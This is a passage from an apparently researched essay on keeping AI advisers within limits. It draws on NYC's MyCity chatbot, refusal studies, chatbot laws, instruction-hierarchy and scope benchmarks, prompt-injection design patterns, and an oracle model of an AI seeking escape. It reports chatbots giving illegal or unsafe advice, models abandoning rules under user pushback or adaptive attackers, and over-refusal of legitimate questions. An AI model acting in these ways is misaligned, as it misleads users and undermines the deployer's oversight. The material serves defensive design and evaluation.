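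The page already had a warning at the time that the bot might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Within days the city put up a more prominent notice that described the bot as a beta product, asked users to double-check its answers, and told them not to use those answers as legal or professional advice. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the bot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, according to Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). A city spokesperson, responding to Engadget for *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024), cited the disclaimer among the site's protections.

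The bot kept giving false answers after the new notice appeared. Reporters asked it whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it said yes. The notice was on the web page, but the model evidently wasn't using it to answer.

Even a business owner who read and believed the notice could not have used it to tell right answers from wrong ones, because it appeared beside every answer. Following it safely meant looking up every answer on the city's own pages, which is the work the bot was supposed to save.

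The city later made visitors accept the bot's limitations before using it, improved some answers, and appeared to narrow the range of questions it would answer. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published in December, found that the bot still gave inconsistent answers to identical questions. Users asked it more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 people rated a reply, and 50 of those ratings were negative. Annoyed people are probably more likely to rate a reply, so these ratings are weak evidence of the quality of a typical answer.

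The two sides' accuracy figures are more informative. The city claimed over 95%. The auditors objected that the city had left some questions out of its count, and they put the figure for August 2025, almost two years after the launch, between 84.8% and 92.7%. By their estimate, about 7% to 15% of questions did not get an answer that the city counted as accurate.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save the city money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

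None of these reports followed what business owners did with the answers, so the case can't show whether the warnings made anyone more careful. It does show that the warnings didn't enforce the constraint the city needed, which was that the bot must never tell a business that something illegal is allowed. The bot broke that constraint under the warning in place before the scandal and under the stronger one added afterwards, so any improvement in the answers had to come from work on the answers themselves.

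### Limiting what people can ask

By 2026 the MyCity page told visitors to ask "an NYC government question only". A free text box accepts any question, so the system still has to decide which ones qualify, and MyCity did this badly. The auditors found that it refused questions about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance, all of which it was meant to answer. In the city's own analysis, the bot failed to answer 23 of the 48 questions that it should have answered.

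Small differences in wording affected whether the bot gave a useful answer. It gave no useful reply to a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when the auditors changed this to "5 year old kid". The auditors point out that such errors may most affect people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language. These people might also have the most trouble looking up the rules themselves.

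A form with fixed fields means the system doesn't have to interpret questions. The patient whose stomach burns after meals could choose where it hurts, how long it has hurt and whether eating makes it worse. She couldn't ask whether she has an ulcer, because the form would have no field for that. If the replies also come from a fixed list, a doctor can read every possible reply in advance, and the constraint is about as secure as it can be.

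If a language model writes the reply from a patient's completed form, the form doesn't restrict the output, and the model may mention an ulcer without the patient asking. At the Sichuan hospital, the chatbot brought up medication far more often than patients did, so restricting the patients' questions would have left much of that advice in place.

Forms also lose information. A patient with a bleeding ulcer may notice black stools, but if the designer forgot to include them, she has nowhere to report the most important fact about her case. An "anything else" box would solve this, but she could then type her question into it.

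### How a refusal is worded

The wording of a refusal can change what the person does next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the refusals by whether the model claimed it was unable to help, cited its provider's rules, objected on ethical grounds, or gave no reason. Most models relied on ethical objections, and the refusals were generally explicit and moralising. The models softened them mainly by offering or supplying a safer alternative, with little attention to the user's feelings.

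Li and colleagues also summarise earlier user studies. In one, people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that explained or redirected. In another, participants disliked direct, unexplained refusals more than replies that gave safe general information but left out the harmful details.

The 16-model study used harmful prompts, but a patient who asks whether she has an ulcer has done nothing wrong, so a moral objection would be absurd and possibly humiliating. Telling her that the system is unable to help is better only if that is true. When an auditor asked MyCity about business trash disposal, it replied, with an apology, that its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics. When asked again, it gave a detailed answer. Anyone who believed the first reply would have concluded that the city had no information on the subject.

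A medical assistant can avoid both mistakes by stating the actual rule and the next step: "This service does not give diagnoses. A doctor will read your answers today." The user studies would suggest adding general information, but this needs more care here than it does for dangerous requests. If a user has just asked about her own ulcer, a paragraph on how doctors treat ulcers comes close to the advice the system has declined to give.

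### Whether people accept the next answer

A refusal can also affect how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment, published in October 2026 as *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They recruited 600 people online and analysed data from the 455 who passed their checks. Each participant made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Every decision had four or five options, two of them good. The participant chose one, read a message from the AI, and could then switch.

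The AI advised a randomly chosen group of 213 people on all eight decisions. The other 242 read in advance that it would advise only when its input was judged to be beneficial. On two decisions picked at random from the third to the sixth, they saw only the words "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

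| Self-rated financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% (115 people) | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

Abstention had significantly different effects on more and less confident people (*p* = 0.016 in the main model). The drop among the less confident was not significant in the same model and could be chance. People's responses depended on how skilled they thought they were, and their actual accuracy did not predict those responses.

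Among the confident participants, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance of the AI's advice more than it increased it. When their first answer was wrong, their acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session if the AI always advised, and rose from 60.6% to 67.2% if it sometimes abstained. These figures come from only 182 decisions.

Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice wears confident people out because they have to weigh each recommendation against their own judgement. Confident participants did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.14 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). But the researchers estimate that lower effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point gap unexplained. Another possible explanation is that confident people were irritated when the AI recommended a different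 good option, which it did for one group where it abstained for the other. But the researchers found that the number of such disagreements did not predict later acceptance.

Unlike a patient using a real system, the participants had not typed a question and been refused. The AI also abstained at random, and all the advice it gave was sound. A real system refuses particular subjects, and its remaining advice may be wrong, in which case users who accept more of it come to more harm. Still, declining one question may change how much the next answer influences the user. Most users of a medical assistant probably don't consider themselves experts, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that a refusal would make them more receptive to later advice.

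### Reminders that the adviser is a machine

New York and California both require reminders for companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. New York's requirement, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (New York State Senate, 2025), has been in force since 5 November 2025. A separate provision, *Section 1701* (New York State Senate, 2025), covers users who express suicidal thoughts. California's rules are in *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), which the governor approved in October 2025. The New York penalty in the table comes from *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* (Mondaq).

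| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must learn that the chatbot is not human | Every user | Users, if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors in any case |
| Repeat reminders | Every three hours of continuing use | Every three hours, for known minors only, with a suggestion to take a break |
| Suicide and self-harm | The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect such expressions and refer the user to crisis services | The operator must maintain a protocol to prevent such content, including referral |
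| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Lawsuits by injured users; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person standard for deciding when operators must tell users they are talking to a machine. It suggests that companies may want to give the notice even where most users would realise this.

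Many advice systems probably fall outside both laws. California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it excludes bots that businesses use only for customer service. New York's law has a similar exclusion, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. A hospital's intake assistant would be hard to describe as a companion, but the case is less clear for a general chatbot that someone has consulted about their marriage for a year.

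The argument for the reminders is about attachment. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, told Gothamist (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*) that people know they are using an AI but start to treat it like a human, and that a reminder interrupts this. If users already know they are using an AI, the reminder's value lies in the interruption. But the reminders come only every three hours, and someone who gets a reply every two minutes would receive 90 replies in that time. At the illustrative rate in Oberman's model, with no fading, 90 replies would raise reliance from zero to about 60%.

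An earlier version of California's bill went further. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it required reminders every three hours for all users, and it required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The final text contains neither requirement. The limit on rewards and encouragement would have restricted the behaviour that builds reliance, which a notice does not do. For suicide and self-harm, where particular words can do serious harm, California required a protocol to prevent the content itself rather than relying on notices.

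The bill also shows that an age rule may do little without an age check. Its special duties apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor, but it doesn't require the operator to find out, so an operator that never asks may never trigger them. Even a reliable check only controls who can use the system, and the advice stays the same unless the system passes the user's age to the model. The user's age may also not be the relevant one, for example when a 40-year-old parent asks how much paracetamol to give a three-year-old.

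### The instrument-panel argument

A reminder interrupts an interface that may otherwise look and sound like a person. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) proposes changing the interface itself so that it behaves "like an instrument panel, not a colleague" and presents outputs as probabilistic pattern matches rather than professional judgements. Sarma also objects to first-person phrasing, and to names such as "copilot" and "assistant" that imply an authority the system lacks.

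Sarma argues that norms can govern an agent only if it has boundaries it will not trade for anything else, and an alarm that halts its processing when a boundary is threatened, without first working out whether halting would score better. Training from human feedback rules out both, in Sarma's account, because it combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single reward that the model learns to maximise. If accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user comes to be worth 101, the model sacrifices accuracy to please the user. On this view, a trained refusal is only a strong preference, and an external filter manages the system without making it an agent. It follows that nothing the system writes can count as testimony or professional judgement, so an interface that suggests otherwise misleads people.

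This premise is open to doubt, because we cannot infer what mechanisms training produced from the fact that a single score shaped the model, and a deployed model does not calculate its reward before each reply. Sarma answers that anything training produces remains a weighted part of the same optimisation, but that is close to assuming the conclusion. The claim is also hard to test, because Sarma holds that no outside observation could prove that a system has the required alarm.

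The interface advice holds even if the adviser is capable of following norms. Sarma also cites Reeves and Nass, whose 1996 book *The Media Equation* describes how people treat computers like real people. If a friendly first-person style makes users trust an adviser more than its accuracy justifies, that is a good reason to change the style. MyCity's answers about tips and cash would have been just as dangerous coming from a true agent. Whether or not the system is an agent, a deployer can measure its error rate and test whether a plainer display makes people check its answers more.

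Sarma reports no such test, and a plainer display would not enforce a constraint on content anyway. A panel that reads "ulcer 40%, acid reflux 35%" doesn't use the first person or imitate a doctor's manner, but it is still a diagnosis based on one patient's symptoms, and the numbers may make it look more authoritative than a sentence would.

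## Constraints written into the task definition

With a plainer display, the system's task is still to answer the patient's question. A deployer can also change that task, usually in the system prompt.

### Declining a request or doing another job

People use "task-level constraint" for two different designs. One keeps a general adviser and tells it what to decline:

> *You answer patients' questions about their health. Do not diagnose the person you are talking to, and do not recommend a treatment, drug or test for them. If they ask for this, say that a doctor has to decide, and offer general information.*

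The other gives the system a job that does not include advising:

> *You prepare a patient's history for the doctor. Ask where the trouble is, when it began, what makes it better or worse, and what medicines the patient takes. If the patient asks a medical question, add it to the list for the doctor. You have finished when the patient has confirmed your summary.*

Suppose the patient whose stomach burns after meals asks whether she has an ulcer. The general adviser has to write something useful about ulcers without applying it to her, and make that distinction in every reply. The history-taker can add her question to the doctor's list and ask when the burning began. Its most useful reply also complies with the constraint, so the model has less reason to drift towards a diagnosis. Google's intake assistant has this kind of job.

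The patient still wants an answer. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play users with ordinary reasons to push against an assigned role. Across five roles, including a tutor and a financial adviser, failures were concentrated where the role required the model to withhold help the user asked for, such as a complete solution or a quick recommendation. Students ask a tutor for answers even though supplying them is not the tutor's job. A history-taker will face the same pressure if its patients are like those in the Sichuan logs. The instruction to pass her question to the doctor may therefore matter as much as the job description, because it gives the model an alternative to granting or refusing the request.

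A history-taker can also give advice by accident. An anxious patient may infer what a doctor would suspect from the question "Have your stools been black?", and a summary that reads "symptoms typical of an ulcer" is a diagnosis. The specification should require the summary to record what the patient reported without interpreting it.

### Why the model follows the deployer at all

A language model reads the system prompt and the patient's message as one text. The deployer's instructions outrank the patient's only because developers train models to follow this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which also ranks anything a tool returns, such as a web page, below the platform, the deployer and the user.

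Their definition works through the roles in that order. Let $B_{i-1}$ be the set of replies that the higher roles still permit, and $C_i$ the set of replies that would satisfy role $i$. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the deployer forbids individualised advice. If a patient asks for an answer in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions by replying in Spanish without individualised advice. If she asks which drug she should take, it can't follow both and should ignore her request. If she makes both requests in one message, the formula, taken literally, also discards the request for Spanish, because it treats everything a role asks for as one set. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a more sensible target for training, in which the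 model rejects the conflicting part of a message and helps with the rest.

To teach the ranking, Guo and colleagues had an attacking model write user messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranked rule. A short program checked each reply, and the training rewarded replies that kept the rule. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model could not succeed by refusing everything. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The score on a test of conflicts between the deployer's and the user's instructions rose from 83% to 95%. The trained model did slightly worse on typical chat questions, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

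This training required rules that a program could check, such as "never reveal this password" or "always mention this word", but no program can check "never give individualised advice". Some of the benefit seems to carry over to vaguer rules, since unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% when the researchers put a written safety policy in the system prompt.

Other models may rank instructions differently. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over formatting, wording and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others were unaffected by the instruction's position. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, usually followed the user. If a hospital runs a model like this on its own computers, perhaps for privacy, patients could override even a well-written task definition by asking.

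### How often a single request breaks the definition

In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, tested 32 model configurations on 499 requests that conflicted with a system prompt. The models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average, 93.8% when it limited topic or stance, and 97.1% when it named the only topic allowed. Recent large models did well on topic and stance limits, with GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scoring about 98%.

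These results are good for a deployer who wants a banking assistant to stay off politics, but less reassuring for the medical constraint. A patient's question about her own stomach and a reply that diagnoses her are both on topic, so a model could never leave the topic of health and still break the constraint in every answer.

McCauley and colleagues also varied the wording of the rule. Models followed the plainly stated rule in 78.3% of direct conflicts, and in 93.2% when added clauses told them to ignore attempts to override it. A third version also prescribed how to refuse, and the score fell to 85.0%. To pass, a reply now had to both follow the rule and give the prescribed refusal, so the drop may mean only that models refused in their own words.

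An earlier benchmark, IHEval, gave a contrary result. Stating the hierarchy in the prompt helped little when instructions conflicted, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026). This may be partly because IHEval tested older models, and partly because "the system prompt takes priority" is a general principle, while the clauses in the newer study reinforced one particular rule. A deployer should probably write "do not diagnose the patient, even if she says her doctor has agreed to it" and say less about which instructions take priority.

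*Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the medical case because its rules cover what an assistant may do within its own field. It includes 300 policies for assistants in 30 industries. In legal services, for example, a client-facing assistant must not give legal advice. The researchers asked models for things the policies forbid, with and without the policy in the system prompt, and counted clear violations.

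| Model | No policy, one request | Policy, one request | Policy, after a few harmless turns | Policy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 11.3% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 12.7% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |

Writing the policy down removed most violations, and asking a few harmless questions first made little difference except with the smallest model. The adaptive attacker was another language model that planned a conversation of up to seven turns and adjusted to each reply. The attacker's column counts a rule as broken if any of five attempts succeeded, so its violation rates are higher than they would be for a single conversation. If the attempts were independent, GPT-4o's 25.1% would correspond to about 5.6% per attempt. The judge's verdicts on these conversations also agreed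 only moderately with human ones. The models are old, but the difference between asking once and persisting is too large to come from the scoring.

### Long conversations and persistent patients

Patients also push repeatedly against safety constraints, without intending an attack. *MedPRESS* (2026) simulates a patient with a false and unsafe belief who argues over five turns, first from personal experience, then from what friends say, then from articles and videos. In one case about taking two products that both contain acetaminophen (paracetamol), GPT-OSS-120B gave safe answers for three turns and then agreed with the patient, so it would have passed a test that stopped at the first answer.

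*SAFE-Teen* (2026) measured how pushback affects chatbots in conversations about adolescent mental health. Even with a prompt written with teenagers in mind, failures on mental-health diagnosis rose by 9.9 percentage points when the teenager objected to the chatbot's limit, and failures on medication advice rose by 7.7. With that prompt, chatbots failed the criterion on mental-health diagnosis in 60% of the cases where it applied, so pushback explains only some of the failures.

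A long conversation may weaken an instruction even when nobody argues against it. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a rule at the start of a 50-turn conversation and checked every reply. Average accuracy fell by 26% from the first turn to the last, though for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it fell by at most 12%. When users added rules one at a time, up to three, average accuracy fell by 63%. These were users' rules about style and format, such as "all responses must be snarky", so a deployer's ban on diagnosis might last longer. But each rule in a task definition will probably hold less well as the deployer adds more.

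Canaverde and colleagues also found that accuracy returned to its first-turn level whenever the user replaced the old rule with a new one. This suggests that models follow recent instructions more closely than earlier ones, and that a deployer could maintain accuracy by restating the task every few turns. However, they did not test repeating the same rule, and accuracy fell faster after each replacement than it had at the start. Contradictions also have a cumulative effect. *IHDec* (2026) reports that the system prompt's priority weakened most when the user contradicted it twice.

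The kind of failure changes as well. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) tested three models in long mental-health dialogues with simulated patients. All three crossed boundaries, but explicit medical guidance was not among the most frequent failures. More often the models reassured the patient without qualification, took on the role of a professional, or encouraged dependence. A task definition that bans diagnoses and treatments should also ban such reassurance, because telling someone with a bleeding ulcer "I'm sure it's nothing serious" can do as much harm as a wrong diagnosis.

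### OffTopicEval

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, ICLR 2026) is the largest test of scope statements. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 purpose-specific agents, including a bank helper, a human-resources helper and a medical appointment scheduler. Each prompt states the agent's role, what it may do and what it must refuse, and includes a fallback reply and examples. They ran the agents on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

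Each agent received 50 in-scope questions, which three people had checked against its policy, and 3,351 out-of-scope questions from a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers also reworded the out-of-scope questions to look in scope for each agent. Including versions in Chinese and Hindi, each model received more than 220,000 questions.

The score combines the share $A$ of in-scope questions that the agent accepts with the average $R$ of its two refusal rates, for plain and for reworded out-of-scope questions:

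$$R = \frac{R_{\text{plain}} + R_{\text{reworded}}}{2}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{2AR}{A+R}.$$

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low, so an agent cannot do well by refusing everything or by answering everything. In English, Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions and refused 99.32% of plain out-of-scope questions but only 28.70% of reworded ones. So $R = (99.32 + 28.70)/2 = 64.01$, and

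$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times 99.05 \times 64.01}{99.05 + 64.01} = 77.77.$$

| Model (English) | In-scope accepted | Plain out-of-scope refused | Reworded out-of-scope refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |
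| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.52% | 25.47% | 1.62% | 23.84 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that all the open-weight models are highly unsafe for purpose-specific use, but their table supports a narrower conclusion, that the choice of model matters a great deal. Two of the closed models refused over 95% of the questions that nearly every open model failed. Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect. It raised Qwen-3 30B's score from 65.10 to 88.64, the best of any open model, and lowered Qwen-3 32B's from 71.61 to 34.17.

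The score can also mislead a deployer. Mistral 24B scores two points higher than Qwen-3 235B but rejects more than a quarter of in-scope questions. If 900 users asked in-scope questions and 100 asked undisguised out-of-scope ones, Qwen would respond wrongly to about 9 users at these rates and Mistral to about 242. Mistral is the better choice only if many users disguise what they are asking.

Answering one out-of-scope question made a model more likely to answer others. In a follow-up with the human-resources helper, the researchers first gave each model a reworded out-of-scope question that it had previously answered, then asked more. Llama-3.3 70B's refusals of plain out-of-scope questions dropped from 99.60% to 52.99%, and its refusals of reworded ones from 68.92% to 2.79%. The model seems to treat the earlier answer as a precedent. A deployer could remove such an answer from the history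 the model reads, if the system detects it.

Lei and colleagues argue that an agent which fails to recognize obvious out-of-scope questions cannot be trusted with subtler policies. That may be too strict, because an appointment scheduler does no harm by answering an algebra exam question, and a model could reasonably be lax about algebra but careful about drugs. They also concede that a high score is necessary but not sufficient. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell banking from biology, whereas a medical assistant has to distinguish between two sentences about stomach acid.

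### Two prompt remedies

The researchers tried adding two instructions for the model to the end of the user's message. The first is a reminder to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond. The second is to restate the question in its simplest form before answering, which strips away misleading wording.

| Model (English) | Score before | With restatement | With reminder | In-scope accepted, before and with reminder |
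|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.92 | 77.25 | 94.99 | 99.62% → 98.29% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65.10 | 83.20 | 91.86 | 84.57% → 86.19% |
| GPT-5 | 89.04 | 92.17 | 91.89 | 99.05% → 98.19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.90 | 83.57 | 71.44 | 96.67% → 56.57% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 63.92 | 57.50 | 51.19 | 73.71% → 37.14% |

Adding a one-sentence reminder improved Llama-3.3 70B's result by 41 points with almost no downside, but the same sentence made Gemma-3 27B refuse nearly two thirds of in-scope questions. The effect also depended on language. With the reminder, Mistral 24B improved in English, but its acceptance of in-scope questions in Hindi fell from 66.57% to 18.57%. Anyone who uses these remedies has to test them on the exact model and in every language the service offers, and count how many legitimate questions are refused.

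Longer task definitions helped up to a point. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18.38% of plain out-of-scope questions when given only the first paragraph of the system prompt, 84.64% with six paragraphs, and 70.69% with all eight. Fine-tuning did worse than prompting. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 2,000 examples of questions to accept or refuse, and both scores fell, one from 50.92 to 8.89.

### Where information ends and advice begins

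Each of these tests assumes that someone has already set the boundary. For advice, setting it is the hard part, and different fields set it in different places. The Google definition depends on the person the advice is fitted to. *Between the Lines* (2026), a study of how to detect investment advice in conversations, uses a definition based largely on the product. It defines investment advice as any product recommendation, or any direct advice meant to lead an investor to a specific decision. It excludes general concepts, market trends, and content about a financial company's own products and strategies.

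That last exemption would be awkward for a bank. If a customer says she is retiring next year and the assistant describes the bank's cautious fund favorably and in detail, the reply is about a company's product but is also plainly a suggestion. The definition is meant for a research dataset, where labels need to be consistent, and a deployer who copied it into a system prompt would exempt replies like this one.

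The same study notes that questions such as "How should I ...?" often lead to individualised advice. A task definition could therefore use the wording of a question to determine the response, so that the model answers "What is an index fund?" but redirects "Should I buy one?". But people also seek advice without asking a question. A patient may only list her symptoms, for example, and the model then has to decide what kind of reply she wants.

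### Laws that regulate the activity

Some laws restrict who may give advice, however the provider describes the service. In the UK, article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order covers advice to investors on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. It does not cover "Shares tend to beat bonds over long periods", which names no particular investment. For most firms authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority, only a personal recommendation counts as regulated advice. Unauthorised businesses don't have this exemption, so "this fund is a good buy", sent in identical words to every user, may be regulated advice when it comes from an unauthorised technology company but not when it comes from an authorised bank. A constraint that bans only individualised advice would permit that message.

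Whether US law regulates decision-support software as a medical device depends partly on who receives its recommendations. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some of this software, but only if it supports a health care professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that gives the same recommendations to patients. A hospital could therefore change whether the exemption applies by changing who receives the output, even if the output stays the same.

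Illinois went furthest with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, which bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but not to make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Penalties run up to $10,000 per violation. Under a law like this, the instruction "you are not a therapist" in a system prompt protects a company only if the model still follows it forty turns into a conversation.

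In the EU, the function a deployer chooses affects how much regulation applies. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a study of patient-support chatbots, notes that a chatbot in class IIa or above under the medical-device rules also counts as high-risk under the AI Act. Small design changes within a function rarely changed the AI Act assessment, except where the chatbot gave legal advice. Whatever its official task, even if that is only to motivate patients, a chatbot can be illegal if it manipulates them by exploiting their vulnerabilities in a way likely to cause significant harm.

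### Character.AI removes the open conversation

After lawsuits over harm to young users, Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. It limited them to two hours of chat a day in the meantime. They could still use the characters for other things, such as making videos and stories.

Companion chat differs from medical advice, but the same design choice applies. An operator that keeps open-ended chat has to recognise every harmful turn, including the gradual ones that single-message checks miss. Character.AI instead removed open-ended chat, the activity in which the harm arose, for users under 18. The constraint now depends on an age check, and it also took the conversations away from teenagers who had come to no harm from them. A system prompt with the instruction "do not form close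 relationships with minors" would have restricted those teenagers less but, on the evidence from long dialogues, would have been much less reliable.

### Where the refused question goes

A teenager who loses access to one chatbot can open another, and a patient can take her question to a general assistant. Suppose 1,000 patients ask a hospital's history-taking system for a diagnosis and it always declines. If 400 of them then ask a general assistant, and it names a likely condition for 90% of those, 360 patients still get individualised advice. The general assistant hasn't seen their records, and no doctor will read the exchange. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would depend on how soon the hospital's doctor replies.

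Whether this defeats the constraint depends on the hospital's aim. The history-taker succeeded all 1,000 times if the aim was to avoid giving unlicensed advice, but it failed 360 times if the aim was to keep patients from acting on a machine's diagnosis, and it may have sent people from a cautious system to a less careful one. A deployer with the second aim should give patients a reason to stay with the history-taker. It can tell them when a doctor will answer, show them that their questions are on the list, and give everyone the same short account of symptoms that need urgent care. That account is general information under the Google definition, and it is the most valuable thing the system can show a patient with black stools.

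## Constraints built into the system architecture

A fixed description of urgent symptoms is safe to show because nobody has to judge, message by message, whether it counts as individualised advice. Architectural constraints extend this idea by replacing that judgement, which people and models both get wrong, with a question that an ordinary program can answer every time. The table shows four ways to do this.

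| Construction | What goes in | What comes out | What the program checks | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | The patient's history | A message about her case | Has a physician signed it? | Advice slips out in the chat |
| Approved answers | A question in her own words | One reply from a fixed list | Is the reply on the list? | The reply doesn't fit what she wrote |
| Approved sources | Her question and passages from a library | A reply based on the passages | Do the passages come from the library? | The model adds to the passages or applies them to her |
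| Fixed structure | The conversation | A form with set fields | Does each field hold a permitted value? | A field allows free text, or holds the wrong value |

### A gate between the conversation and the advice

In a gated system such as g-AMIE, one part talks to the patient and another drafts the diagnosis and plan. The gate requires no medical knowledge because it only checks for a physician's signature.

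The part that talks to the patient may still hint at the draft if it can read it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prevent this. The paper is about prompt injection, in which text that a model reads, such as an email, contains instructions that take over its behaviour. In the "dual LLM" pattern, one model plans and uses tools, while a second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text. The first model refers to the second one's results only by a label, which ordinary software replaces with the contents at the end. In a hospital, the model that talks to the patient could write "Here is the doctor's message", followed by a label. The software would insert the message once a physician had signed it, so the model would never read the draft and couldn't reveal it.

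Hiding a password from a model works because the model has no other way to learn it. But a language model already knows a great deal of medicine, and this one has heard the patient's whole story. It can arrive at "ulcer" without seeing the draft, so the chat still needs a filter.

Another pattern from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, context minimisation, instead hides what the patient wrote. The system turns the user's request into a database query, then deletes the request before composing the reply. In their example, a customer tries to trick a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount and fails because the original message is gone when the model writes the quote. They list a medication-leaflet chatbot and a diagnosis chatbot among the pattern's uses.

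The same pattern could also make replies less individual. Suppose a first stage reduces the patient's message $X$ to one of $m$ topics, $T$, and the model that writes the reply $Y$ sees only the topic. Then

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;T) \le \log_2 m,$$

where $I$ measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. With 32 topics, the reply can reflect at most five bits of what the patient wrote. It can't take account of her age, her other medicines or her two months of pain.

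Five bits can still convey a diagnosis if the first stage picks the topic by interpreting a patient's symptoms. A patient who describes burning after meals and receives a page headed "Stomach ulcers" will take the heading as a diagnosis. The first stage should therefore use only topics the patient has named, or topics that describe the complaint rather than its cause, such as "stomach pain".

### Approved answers and the low-bandwidth oracle

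A deployer can also limit the model to choosing among replies that a doctor has approved. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the general version an action selector. The system in their customer-service example can only fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the settings for passwords and payments.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, gave an early formal account of how restricting an AI's answers limits harm. They define an oracle as an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that escaping earns it the highest reward, and that at least one possible answer, $e$, would lead people to release it. An oracle that can give any answer will give $e$. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list $L = \{l_1, \dots, l_m\}$ that excludes $e$. In the extreme case, the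 list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, designers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. Escaping would still earn the oracle the highest reward, but no permitted answer achieves that, so it does best by answering well.

The list also restricts what people can ask. In one example, $L$ is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. If $r(o)$ is the rank that the chosen company turns out to have, the oracle's reward is

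$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1},$$

which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. The oracle can name a company but can't give reasons or warn that the whole market is about to fall. Its answer may also cause the outcome, if investors hear the name and bid up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anybody hears it.

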